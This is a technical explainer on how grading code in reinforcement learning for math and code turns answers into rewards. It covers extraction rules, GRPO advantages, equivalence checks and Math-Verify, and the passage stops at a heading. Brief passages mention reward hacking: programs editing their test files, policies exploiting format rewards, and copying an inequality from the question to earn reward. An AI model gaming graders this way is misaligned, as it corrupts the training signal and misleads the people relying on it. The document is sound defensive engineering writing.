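# Answer-extraction and grading-code errors in reinforcement learning on math and code

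## How a grading program turns an answer into a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. In mathematics, the program compares the model's final answer with a stored one, and in coding, it runs the model's code against tests. The program marks each of the model's attempts right or wrong, and a training algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those marked right. This stage of training needs no worked solutions to copy and no human ratings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the method is now the basis of most open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

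The grading program sometimes makes mistakes. It can reject a correct answer written in unfamiliar notation, accept a broken program because no test reaches the bug, or crash before returning a verdict. The training algorithm has no other information about correctness, so both the mistakes and the correct verdicts affect what the model learns.

### One training step

A problem might ask for the area, in square metres, of a rectangle measuring 3/4 of a metre by 2/3 of a metre, with the final answer in a box. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts the problem several times, say eight. Each complete attempt, including the working and the answer, is called a rollout. Rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A grader (many papers write "verifier") then gives each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the stored reference answer, 1/2, and 0 otherwise.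 The algorithm uses the eight rewards to make a small change to the model's parameters, then moves on to other problems.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, splits the change to the model's parameters into two factors. One is the direction that makes a given response more probable, and the other is a score for how good the response was. A positive score moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative score moves them the opposite way. The grader affects only the score.

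*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That comes to about 5.3 million graded rollouts, far more than people could read.

### Two grading pipelines

A math grader usually works in three steps. It extracts the final answer from the response, normalises it (strips spaces, converts notation to a standard form) and compares it with the reference answer. Math-Verify, an open-source grading library, follows the same steps, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. It converts answers into the format of SymPy, a Python package for symbolic algebra, before comparing them.

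A code grader extracts the program from the response, runs it on the test inputs in isolation, with limits on time and memory, and checks the outputs. For the contest problems in *DeepSeek-R1*, the program had to pass hidden tests of both correctness and speed. *DeepSeek-R1* also used problems from real bug reports on GitHub, for which the repaired code had to pass the project's unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour.

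| Stage | Math | Code | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | A stored answer, such as 1/2 | A stored set of tests | The answer or an expected output is wrong; the tests leave cases out |
| Extraction | Find the final answer | Find the program | The extractor takes the wrong passage, or finds none |
| Preparation | Normalise the notation | Run the program in isolation | The parser garbles the answer; a missing library or a short time limit stops a sound program |
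| Decision | Compare with the reference | Check the output of each test | The comparison or the tests are too strict or too loose |
| Report | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 | 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | A crash in the grader itself counts as 0 |

Gupta and Joshi add file access as another source of grading errors. If a submitted program can access its test files, it can change them, which would make a reported pass meaningless.

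The grade an answer receives can depend on which packages are installed. TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, includes a grader for competition mathematics that takes the model's answer from between two tags and the reference answer from the box in the stored solution. The grader compares the two as mathematical expressions if the Math-Verify package is installed; otherwise, it strips the whitespace and compares them as strings. With the same training code, a rollout that answers 0.5 to the rectangle problem should earn 1 on a machine with Math-Verify but earns 0 on one without it.

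### Naming the errors

A false negative is a correct rollout that the grader rejects, and a false positive is an incorrect one that it accepts. Recall is the share of correct rollouts that the grader accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect rollouts it accepts.

Suppose a grader marks 1,000 rollouts, of which 400 are correct. It accepts 360 of the correct rollouts and 12 of the 600 incorrect ones, so its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%. Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, is 0.88. The false omission rate, the share of rejected rollouts that were correct, is 40 out of 628, or about 6%.

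Studies of grader errors usually count a rollout as correct if its final answer is correct. If the right answer is 1/2, a rollout that reaches 1/2 through two mistakes that cancel out is therefore correct. Gupta and Joshi note that this standard is a choice, and that the same rollout is a false positive for anyone who wants valid reasoning.

Counting errors also requires a more reliable grader than the one being studied. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained on sums of decimal numbers, whose correct answers are certain, and deliberately added errors to the grader. During training, they tracked the average reward from the faulty grader, which training pushes up, and the average oracle reward, which a perfect grader would have given the same rollouts. Outside such controlled settings, the oracle reward is often impractical or impossible to compute, so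 it can be unclear whether a rising training curve reflects better answers or more grading errors in the model's favor.

A wrong reference answer is a different fault from a grading error, but both give the policy the same bad rewards. If someone had typed 1/3 as the answer to the rectangle problem, a flawless grader would reject every rollout that ended in 1/2 and reward any that ended in 1/3. Improving the extraction or comparison code would not help, because the error is in the dataset. In coding, the tests serve as the reference, and they can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems. DeepSeek-AI lacked the original tests for its problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, so it had a language model write programs to generate new ones, then used known correct submissions to remove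 the invalid tests.

### From rewards to advantages

The most common way to convert rewards into scores is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the score of rollout i, known as its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group differ. A reward of 1 therefore has no fixed value. It counts for a lot when the other rollouts failed and for little when most of them succeeded.

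*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact advantages for rewards of 0 and 1. If the grader accepts k of the G rollouts, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G. Each accepted rollout then has an advantage of √((G−k)/k), and each rejected one has −√(k/(G−k)).

| Group of eight | Truly correct | Accepted | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
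|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grading error | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| One correct rollout rejected | 4 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One incorrect rollout accepted | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Without errors, training pushes the four correct rollouts up and the four incorrect ones down with equal force.

In the second group one correct rollout, perhaps the one that answered 0.5, has an advantage of −0.77, the same as the four that got the problem wrong. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gives every token (a word or a piece of one) in a rollout the same advantage, so training makes the sound multiplication less probable along with the decimal point. The error also gives the three accepted rollouts larger positive advantages than they would have had, and makes the advantages of the four wrong ones less negative. Overall, the group still favors correct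 answers, since the advantages of the four correct rollouts add up to about 3.1, compared with 4 under proper grading.

In the third group, which has no such balance, all eight rollouts are wrong and the grader accepts one by mistake. That rollout has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. The policy's entire training signal from this problem therefore comes from the error. Likewise, if all eight rollouts are correct and the grader rejects one, the rejected rollout has an advantage of −2.65.

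Bay and Yearick also show that the whole update equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average accepted rollout and the average rejected one, where each rollout stands for the parameter change that would make it more probable. Ignoring that difference, the update from the third group is about two-thirds the size of the update from the first (0.331 against 0.5). A variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The mistaken rollout then has an advantage of 0.875, and the ratio between the two updates falls to 44%, though the false positive still determines the update's direction.

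### Why a unanimous group teaches nothing

If all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, which is why Gupta and Joshi's version of the formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) GRPO learns from differences between rewards, so it learns nothing from a group of eight failures or eight successes.

Groups in which every rollout has the same result give no signal, and they are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all eight rollouts have the same result is p⁸ + (1−p)⁸. That is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems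 would give no signal.

If the extractor fails on all eight rollouts, every reward is zero, the policy learns nothing, and the training curve looks the same as it would if the problems were too hard. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, therefore lists the extractor among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

Occasional grading errors create a training signal where there should be none. On a problem that the policy never solves, a grader with a false positive rate of only 1% would accept at least one of eight rollouts in about 8% of groups, provided its errors are independent. Each of those groups would produce a large advantage for a wrong answer. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards groups whose rollouts all get the same grade and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. A group of eight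 wrong rollouts with one mistaken acceptance counts as mixed, so the filter keeps it.

### Where the method came from, and why its rewards looked safe

GRPO is older than the term RLVR. *DeepSeekMath* used it with scores from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict how good a response is. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the term RLVR and replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The function gave a reward of 10 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and the model was trained with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. DeepSeek-AI then combined rule-based rewards with GRPO on a large scale. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the approach spread quickly.

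Grading by a fixed rule was appealing partly because it seemed immune to reward hacking, in which a policy trained against a reward model drifts towards poor responses that the model scores highly. DeepSeek-AI had observed this failure in large training runs and gave it as a reason to avoid neural reward models for reasoning tasks. Karpathy (2025), in *2025 LLM Year in Review*, called the rewards of RLVR "objective (non-gameable)" and credited that property with making much longer training possible. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier survey in which Srivastava and Aggarwal argued that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

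A string comparison gives the same result each time it checks a given answer, and persuasive wording doesn't affect it, but the result can still be wrong. Compiling and testing a program shows only that it compiles and passes those tests. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Even for the remaining tasks, ordinary software extracted and compared the answers. That software could have bugs, and GRPO trains the model to produce more of whatever the software accepts.

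## Setting the answer format and extracting the answer

An expression such as 11 − 6√2 can be written in many more ways than a whole number can, so the people who build training sets discard or rewrite a large share of problems before training starts. The prompt then tells the policy where to put its answer, and the extractor looks for it there. Each of these steps can introduce errors before the grader compares the answers.

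### Choosing questions with checkable answers

*Big-Math* (2025) includes only open-ended problems with a single verifiable solution that can be written as a closed-form expression. The open-ended requirement excludes multiple-choice questions, which a policy can get right by guessing. If the policy guessed randomly among four options, at least one of eight rollouts would be accepted in 90% of groups, regardless of its reasoning. Big-Math rewrote 47,000 multiple-choice questions as open-ended ones.

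*DAPO* made every answer an integer, as in the AIME competition. The problems came from the web and from competition sites, and a language model rewrote those with more complicated answers. The model identified the form of the original answer, restated the problem, solved the new version and gave the resulting integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the new problem was a + b + c. The dataset has about 17,000 problems.

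The worked example in the DAPO paper contains an error that the rewriting hides. The original problem is to find the smallest x that satisfies x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the paper gives the answer as 11 − 2√6. The rewritten problem gives the form of the answer as k − m√n and requires k + m + n, which is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19. But completing the square gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, a circle of radius 6√2, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. The new reference answer is right only by luck, because 11 + 6 + 2 is also 19.

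Adding the three numbers discards their order, so a rollout that arrives at 11 − 2√6 (about 6.1) earns the same reward as one that arrives at 11 − 6√2 (about 2.5). The rewritten question also has several defensible answers, because it doesn't require the square root to be in simplest form. A rollout that leaves the answer as 11 − √72 would add 11, 1 and 72, get 84 and be marked wrong. DAPO describes the rewritten problems as satisfactory "in most cases" but gives no error rate.

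Keeping only the problems that already have integer answers avoids these faults, but it discards a lot of data. *ReDiPPO* (2026) trained on the 40,188 problems with integer answers among the roughly 103,000 in DeepMath-103K. This filter removed about 60% of the collection, including every problem whose answer is a fraction, an algebraic expression, an interval or a matrix. The policy therefore gets no practice at giving such answers.

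### Wrong and incomplete reference answers

Even well-known datasets contain wrong answers. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 random problems from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and compared the stored answers with those of OpenAI's o3 model. Eleven stored answers were wrong, and nine questions were ambiguous. Together, these make up 2% of the sample, which is probably an underestimate because this method misses any error that o3 also made.

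Training sets compiled from other datasets can be much worse. *RREDCoT* (2026) reports that a manual inspection of a set derived from open-rs, a compilation of about 7,000 math problems, found an error rate of 15 (presumably percent). The errors were concentrated in problems that looked easy but were labeled "Hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of these had wrong answers, which *RREDCoT* suggests could be why the model had trouble learning them. Its developers then kept only problems with worked solutions.

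Filtering by difficulty can increase the share of problems with wrong stored answers. Before training, ReDiPPO sampled eight responses to each problem, dropped the problems that the policy solved every time and kept those it never solved. This saves computation, but a competent policy will almost never match a wrong stored answer, so nearly all the problems with wrong answers stay in. If 20 problems in 1,000 have wrong answers and the filter removes 500 others that the policy always solves, the error rate rises from 2% to 4%.

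A wrong reference answer usually only wastes computation, because every rollout in the group fails. It does damage when one rollout happens to make a mistake that produces the same wrong answer, because a lone accepted rollout gets the largest possible advantage.

An incomplete reference answer causes harm more regularly. Suppose a problem asks for the solutions of x² = 4 and the dataset stores only 2. The grader will fail a rollout that gives both 2 and −2 and pass one that omits −2. Since a policy can easily produce both kinds of rollout, many groups will contain both, and training will teach the policy to drop the second solution.

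### Extraction rules

Most extractors look for a marker specified in the prompt. The most common in mathematics is `\boxed{}`, a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a box around the answer. Other prompts specify a last line beginning with "Answer:", or the `####` that precedes the answer in GSM8K's solutions. An older convention, from the Minerva model, is the sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct."

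The last-number rule needs no marker. It takes whatever number comes last in the response, which is how *Tulu 3* scores GSM8K.

A grader can also try several rules in order, using each one only if the earlier ones found nothing. For the multiple-choice exam questions in AGIEval, Tulu 3 first looks for the exact phrase requested in the prompt, then for looser versions such as "answer is". If those fail, it takes the last letter in parentheses. As a last resort, it takes the last capital letter standing alone, which could be the pronoun "I" in a closing sentence such as "I hope this helps".

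The table below applies three extraction rules to six invented endings for the rectangle problem, whose answer is 1/2. The box rule takes the contents of the last box, and the last-number rule takes the last whole number, decimal or fraction written with a slash. The comparison with the correct answer is assumed to be perfect, so 0.5 counts as 1/2.

| End of the response | Correct? | Last box | "Answer:" line | Last number |
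|---|---|---|---|---|
| `The area is \boxed{\frac{1}{2}}.` | Yes | 1/2, reward 1 | Nothing, reward 0 (**error**) | 2, reward 0 (**error**) |
| `Answer: 0.5` | Yes | Nothing, reward 0 (**error**) | 0.5, reward 1 | 0.5, reward 1 |
| `So the area is 1/2.` | Yes | Nothing, reward 0 (**error**) | Nothing, reward 0 (**error**) | 1/2, reward 1 |
| `The area is \boxed{1/2} and the perimeter is \boxed{17/6}.` | Yes | 17/6, reward 0 (**error**) | Nothing, reward 0 (**error**) | 17/6, reward 0 (**error**) |
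| `The area is \boxed{17/12}, which is over 1/2.` | No | 17/12, reward 0 | Nothing, reward 0 | 1/2, reward 1 (**error**) |
| `Split the side of 3/4 into 1/4 and 1/2` (cut off here) | No answer | Nothing, reward 0 | Nothing, reward 0 | 1/2, reward 1 (**error**) |

The box and "Answer:" rules make three errors each, all false negatives. The last-number rule makes four, two of which are false positives.

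### How often models use the requested format

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) recorded which rule found the answer in about 84,000 GSM8K responses from each of three models. The prompt asked for the answer on its own line after `####`. The extractor looked for that marker first, then a boxed answer, then the words "the answer is", and finally the last number.

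Their figures also show how a stricter extractor would have scored the responses. The third column of the table below gives the share of responses that both used `####` and were correct.

| Model | Responses that used `####` | Score if only `####` counts | Score with the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B | 99.9% | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9% | 77% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 1% | 78% |

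Qwen scores highest of the three with the full chain, and Llama is not far behind Tülu. The strict rule puts Tülu well ahead of Qwen and makes Llama appear unable to do grade-school arithmetic.

Qian and He accepted only boxed answers for MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3.1-8B gave no boxed answer in 27.7% of its responses, Tülu-3-8B in 4.9% and Qwen2.5-7B in 2.6%. The parser failed on fewer than 0.1% of each model's responses. Missing boxes therefore caused nearly all the extraction failures and just over half of Llama's zero scores. Most of the other two models' zero scores came from boxed answers that were marked incorrect.

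A response without a box may not have contained a correct answer either. Qian and He also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, so some of the missing boxes must have come from responses that were cut off. In a separate experiment on 500 of the MATH problems, they let each model reason up to a set limit, then added "Final answer:" and the opening of a box for it to complete. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 1% of Llama's answers were unreadable. Llama could therefore nearly always fill in a box when given one, but these figures don't show how many of the unboxed responses had been right.

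Tulu 3 found that models often did not use the Minerva sentence on MATH, even when given four examples of it. It replaced the single extraction rule with three, which looked for the Minerva sentence, the last bracketed answer, and the text between the last two dollar signs (which mark mathematics in LaTeX). This change alone sometimes raised a model's score by up to 10 points.

### How extractors misread an answer

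Many extractors use a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, and nested braces can break a simple one. A pattern that reads from `\boxed{` to the next closing brace works for `\boxed{5}`, but for `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` it returns `\frac{1`, which is not a valid expression. Reading to the last closing brace on the line fixes that case, but if the line has two boxes, it also captures the text between them.

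The reliable method is to count braces. Verma gives a short extractor that starts counting at 1 after `\boxed{`, adds 1 for every opening brace, subtracts 1 for every closing brace and stops at 0. For `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` the count goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the extractor returns the whole fraction.

Verma's extractor returns an answer only if the response has exactly one box, so it rejects a rollout that boxes an intermediate result as well as the final answer, or that boxes the same correct answer twice. Taking the last box handles both cases but fails on the response in the table that adds the perimeter.

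To save time, an extractor may search only the last few hundred characters of a response. If the policy boxes its answer and then writes a long paragraph checking it, the box falls outside this window. A long answer, such as a matrix, can also start before the window, so the extractor finds the end of the box but not the beginning.

A policy might include units in its boxed answer, as in `\boxed{0.5 \text{ m}^2}`. If the extractor passes on the whole contents of the box, the comparison code has to handle the unit. If it takes the last number in the box, it returns the exponent 2 instead of 0.5. Punctuation can also matter. For one set of problems, Tulu 3 removes the final period and any dollar signs before comparing answers.

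**A mismatch between the prompt and the model's habits.** The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, used to show each model five examples ending in the Minerva sentence and then look for that sentence in its responses. Many models had learned to box their answers and did so anyway. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists some of the answers that the old extractor missed, including "Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars". (For another, a box containing 41, the list gives Math-Verify's reading as 4, which is either a misprint or a new extraction error.)

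Hugging Face regraded all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, and scores rose by 4.66 points on average. Scores for the DeepSeek models almost tripled, which Hugging Face attributes to their boxed answers. The average gain can't be attributed to extraction alone, because Math-Verify also parses and compares answers better. The largest gains were in algebra, where many answers are sets or matrices.

The same mismatch can arise in training when someone reuses a dataset. The DAPO problems circulate with at least two prompts, one specifying a last line that begins with "Answer:" and the other a boxed answer. An extractor that reads only boxed answers would reject rollouts that follow the first prompt.

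**Some responses contain no single answer.** In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 responses to multiple-choice questions and identify the option each model meant. Some responses argued for C and then ended with "Answer: A". Others gave one option's letter with another option's text. An extractor will still return a letter for such a response, but the choice is arbitrary.

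### Responses cut off before the answer

Every training run limits the length of a rollout. A rollout that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so the grader gives it the same reward as a wrong answer. This is not a false negative by the usual definition, since there is no correct answer to reject, but it can harm training just as much because the policy learns to avoid reasoning that may have been sound.

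Verma describes a first run on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, in which every rollout hit the 256-token limit and failed. A later run with a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off only about 3% of rollouts, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

Truncation is harder to notice when the extractor falls back on the last number. In another of Verma's examples, a Qwen3 model used up its 512 tokens on reasoning before writing its boxed answer. The extractor took a number from the middle of the working as the answer, so a failure caused by the length limit looked like poor mathematics.

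DAPO tested leaving truncated rollouts out of the update. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 30% to 36%, and training became more stable. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is about two problems, although DAPO averaged the results over 32 attempts at each.

Leaving out truncated rollouts also removes any pressure to finish in time. DAPO later added a penalty that grows gradually as a rollout approaches the limit. The maximum length was 20,480 tokens, and the penalty applied to the last 4,096 of them:

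$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{16{,}384 - \text{length}}{4{,}096}$$

DAPO scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one −1, then adds the length penalty. A correct rollout of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Accuracy rose from 38% to 41% when this penalty was added.

### Strict or lenient extraction

Verma compares three kinds of parser and argues for strict extraction, in which a missing or malformed box counts as no answer. The last-number rule often extracts an intermediate result, though it looks best on a dashboard because it finds a number in almost every response. A box-only rule finds fewer answers and so shows how many responses were malformed or cut off. A parser that compares values accepts equivalent forms such as 1/2 and 0.5, and Verma recommends combining it with the box-only rule. Verma describes each parser's errors but doesn't count them.

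Molfese and colleagues measured how well the answers extracted by regular expressions agreed with those identified by human readers, using multiple-choice questions and eight fairly small models. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 97.9 when the prompt required a fixed format such as "Answer: C" and 84.3 when the model was prompted to reason first. The human readers agreed with one another at 97.0 even on the responses with reasoning, so the answers were usually clear to a person.

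A drawback of the fixed format was that the models answered without reasoning first. On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions, the regular expressions gave nearly the same accuracy for both prompts: 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format. When the researchers used xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers, the scores were 60.3% and 58.0%. Reasoning had apparently helped by about two points, but the regular expressions missed enough answers to hide the gain. A prompt can mostly avoid this drawback by letting the model reason freely and fixing only the format of the last line, as the "Answer:" prompt for the DAPO problems does.

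The best choice also depends on the purpose. An evaluation that compares models' mathematical ability should be lenient, because the models have learned different formats and a strict rule would partly measure which format each one learned. In training there is only one policy, and it can learn the format. If some correct rollouts in a group use a box and others don't, a strict grader rewards only the boxed ones, so boxes become more common and false negatives become rarer. Part of the early rise in reward then comes from formatting, so it can overstate the gain in reasoning. Under a lenient rule, training reinforces whatever produces false positives, so they don't become rarer.

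This argument works only if the policy already uses the format sometimes. With `####` as the only accepted marker, about 1.2% of Llama's GSM8K responses would have earned a reward. At that rate, assuming independent rollouts, 91% of groups of eight would contain no accepted rollout. Verma solves this by first training the model on a few hundred worked solutions, so that it uses the box before reinforcement learning begins. Some recipes add a small reward for using the format, but the policy can exploit that reward.

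Trying the box first, then the "Answer:" line, then the last number is a reasonable compromise if the last rule is restricted. Without the restriction, this chain gets four of the six endings in the table right, but fails on the response with two boxes and the one that was cut off. The software that generates rollouts can flag those that reached the length limit, so the grader can skip the last-number rule for them. That removes the false positive on the cut-off response and leaves the two-box response as the only error.

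## Deciding whether two mathematical answers are equal

The comparison code receives two short strings, such as `0.5` from the policy and `\frac{1}{2}` from the dataset, and returns yes or no. In most graders it doesn't receive the question, which might have asked for a fraction in lowest terms or a length in metres.

### Five methods, from narrow to broad

Graders combine five methods of comparing answers. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing graders, recommends using the simplest rule that accepts every valid answer to a task. A broader rule recognises more correct answers but can also accept more wrong ones.

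| Method | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | `C` and `C` | Rejects `016` for `16` |
| String normalisation | `100,000` and `100000` | Accepts `1,2` for `12` |
| Numeric tolerance | `0.50` and `0.5` | Accepts `0.0000009` for `0.0000001` |
| Symbolic comparison | `x(x+1)` and `x^2+x` | Accepts `36-4x^2` for `4(3-x)(3+x)` when the question asks for factors |
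| Type-specific rules | `5, 3, 2` and `2, 3, 5`, as sets | Accepts `5, 3` for `3, 5` when the question asks for a and b in that order |

Exact matching works for multiple-choice letters but for few other kinds of answer. A grader can instead normalise answers, removing differences that shouldn't matter, and then compare the strings. The DAPO grader works this way, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* (2025) contains an adapted copy. The grader removes spaces, dollar signs and a list of words that includes "square", "km" and "cm". It correctly reduces a boxed `0.5 \text{ m}^2` to `0.5`.

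The same deletions make some different answers identical. Both `5 km` and `5 cm` become `5`. The code removes commas from any answer that otherwise contains only digits, which is right for `100,000` but turns the two solutions `1,2` into `12`. It also keeps only the text after the last equals sign, so every equation that ends in `= 0` becomes `0`. These faults matter little on DAPO's own dataset, where every answer is an integer, but they would matter if someone reused the grader on a dataset with other kinds of answers.

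A numeric comparison converts both answers to floating-point numbers and accepts a small difference. In NVIDIA's example, answers a and b match if

$$|a-b| \le \max\left(10^{-6}\cdot\max(|a|,|b|),\ 10^{-6}\right)$$

Only the relative part of the tolerance scales with the answers. If the correct answer is a probability of 0.0000001, an answer nine times as large is still within the absolute tolerance. NVIDIA advises choosing tolerances based on the task's units and expected precision. This conversion also fails on `\frac{1}{2}` and `\sqrt{2}`, which aren't written as decimal numbers.

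Symbolic comparison parses each answer into an expression, subtracts one from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. In the SymPy tutorial's example, subtracting x² + 2x + 1 from (x + 1)² gives 0, while subtracting x² − 2x + 1 gives 4x. The subtraction is necessary because SymPy's `==` operator tests only whether two expressions have the same form, as SymPy's *Development Tips* warns. A grader that compared parsed answers with `==` would reject many equal pairs.

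Sets, intervals and matrices need their own rules. *MARIO Eval* (Zhang, Li and Fan, 2024) sorts answers into ten types, plus an eleventh for everything else, and applies a different comparison to each. The toolkit ignores order in a set and compares a vector entry by entry. It accepts (1.0, 4.5) for the midpoint (1, 9/2) and [−2, 1) for x ∈ [−2, 1). The graders released with the MATH dataset and with ToRA, a math model, rejected both answers.

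The hard part is identifying an answer's type. The text `(1, 2)` can mean a point or an open interval, and `3, 5` can mean a set or an ordered pair. Zhang and colleagues therefore include an option to give the question to a language model when the rules fail.

### The leading-zero bug

Most graders run several of these methods in sequence, and a mistake in the sequence can keep a working method from running. NeMo-Skills, NVIDIA's toolkit for evaluating models, used Math-Verify for symbolic comparison but first compared simple literals as strings. Armstrong (2025), in *FIX math verify handle leading zeros and int literals cases*, reported that NeMo-Skills marked `016` wrong when the reference answer was `16`. Math-Verify already handled leading zeros correctly, but the string comparison rejected the answer before Math-Verify could run.

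The bug caused the toolkit to misgrade a problem from the 2025 AIME. Contestants in that competition enter every answer as three digits, so `016` is a reasonable way for a model to write 16. The fix, which NVIDIA merged on December 4, 2025, sends numbers to Math-Verify if they don't match as strings, while plain words that don't match still fail immediately. Armstrong also added `016` and `007` to the automated tests.

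A grader can safely accept an answer as soon as its text matches the reference, since identical text nearly always has the same meaning. If the text differs, the grader should try a stronger comparison, when one is available, before rejecting the answer. The DAPO grader has no stronger comparison and no rule for leading zeros, so it also rejects `016` when the reference is `16`.

### Math-Verify, step by step

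The library has two main functions. `parse` finds an answer in a text and converts it into a SymPy object, and `verify` compares the parsed reference with the parsed response.

In Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, the user first chooses what `parse` should look for: LaTeX, plain expressions such as `1/2`, or literal strings such as `A`. By default, it looks for both LaTeX and plain expressions. The documentation recommends this default for model responses, along with a prompt that asks for a boxed answer and a setting that gives boxed answers top priority. For reference answers, the right choice depends on how the dataset stores them. The documentation advises against combining literal strings with the other targets, because a search for A, B, C or D often finds a stray letter in the text.

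`parse` then tries its search patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches several times, `parse` tries the last match first. It returns the first match that converts successfully, so if the contents of a box don't parse, it can fall back on a less reliable candidate elsewhere in the response.

LaTeX must be inside delimiters such as dollar signs or a box. If a dataset stores a reference as a bare `\frac{1}{2}`, the LaTeX search may find nothing in it. NVIDIA's example code avoids this by putting every reference in a box before parsing it.

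The library cleans up the text before conversion: it reads `10 cm` as 10, `10%` as 0.1 and `x = 1` as 1, and it can repair malformed LaTeX, reading `frac13` as 1/3. Hugging Face recommends turning off the repair of malformed operators during training, so that the policy earns a reward only for valid LaTeX, but this repair can stay on during evaluation.

`verify` starts with quick tests, comparing the normalised strings and then the structure of the expressions. For numerical expressions, it next checks whether the values agree to a set precision and whether the difference simplifies to zero. It has separate rules for inequalities, sets, intervals and matrices. Simplifying some expressions can take very long, so the library stops any comparison that exceeds a time limit. The wrapper in CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* allows 30 seconds by default, and a rollout usually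 gets no reward if the comparison times out.

The rectangle problem shows the numerical steps. Suppose the reference is `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}` and the response ends with `\boxed{0.5}`.

1. `parse` finds each box and takes its contents.
2. It converts the reference to the exact fraction 1/2 and the response to the floating-point number 0.5.
3. `verify` compares the strings, which differ.
4. It compares the values to a fixed number of decimal places. CAMEL-AI's default is six, at which both are 0.500000, so the answer passes.

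By the same rule, 0.333333 matches 1/3 but 0.333 doesn't. If a question asks for three decimal places and the dataset stores 0.333, an answer of 1/3 will also be marked wrong at this setting. Hugging Face therefore tells users to set the precision themselves when the reference answers contain decimals.

### Why the order of the two answers matters

`verify` takes the reference answer as its first argument and the policy's answer as its second. Swapping them can change the verdict, even though mathematical equality is symmetric.

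Math-Verify's result can depend on which of two equivalent answers is the reference. If the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2 and the policy outputs the interval (1, 2), Math-Verify parses the first as a pair of inequalities and the second as an interval, finds that they describe the same numbers, and accepts the answer. If the reference is (1, 2) and the policy outputs 1 < x < 2, Math-Verify rejects the answer.

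Hugging Face designed the rule this way to prevent a policy from earning reward by copying the question. Suppose a problem asks for the solution of x − 1 > 0, and the reference answer is (1, ∞). A policy could copy x − 1 > 0 into the box without solving it, and the inequality would still describe the correct set. If the grader converted inequalities to intervals in both directions, it would accept the copied answer, and training would reinforce the copying.

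This protection causes some false negatives, because a policy that solves the problem and writes x > 1 also fails. It applies only to references stored as intervals. The `allow_set_relation_comp` setting permits the comparison in both directions, which is reasonable when the questions don't contain the inequality to be solved.

Math-Verify also treats chains of equations asymmetrically. The answer a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 passes when the reference is 101, because the chain ends in the right number, but the answer 101 fails when the reference is the whole chain. Math-Verify assumes that the dataset's author stored each reference in the preferred form.

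If a programmer passes the two arguments in the wrong order, the code raises no error and still grades ordinary numbers correctly. On inequality problems, however, it rejects valid intervals and rewards inequalities copied from the problem. A test with one interval and one inequality, run in both orders, would reveal the mistake.

### How other graders differ

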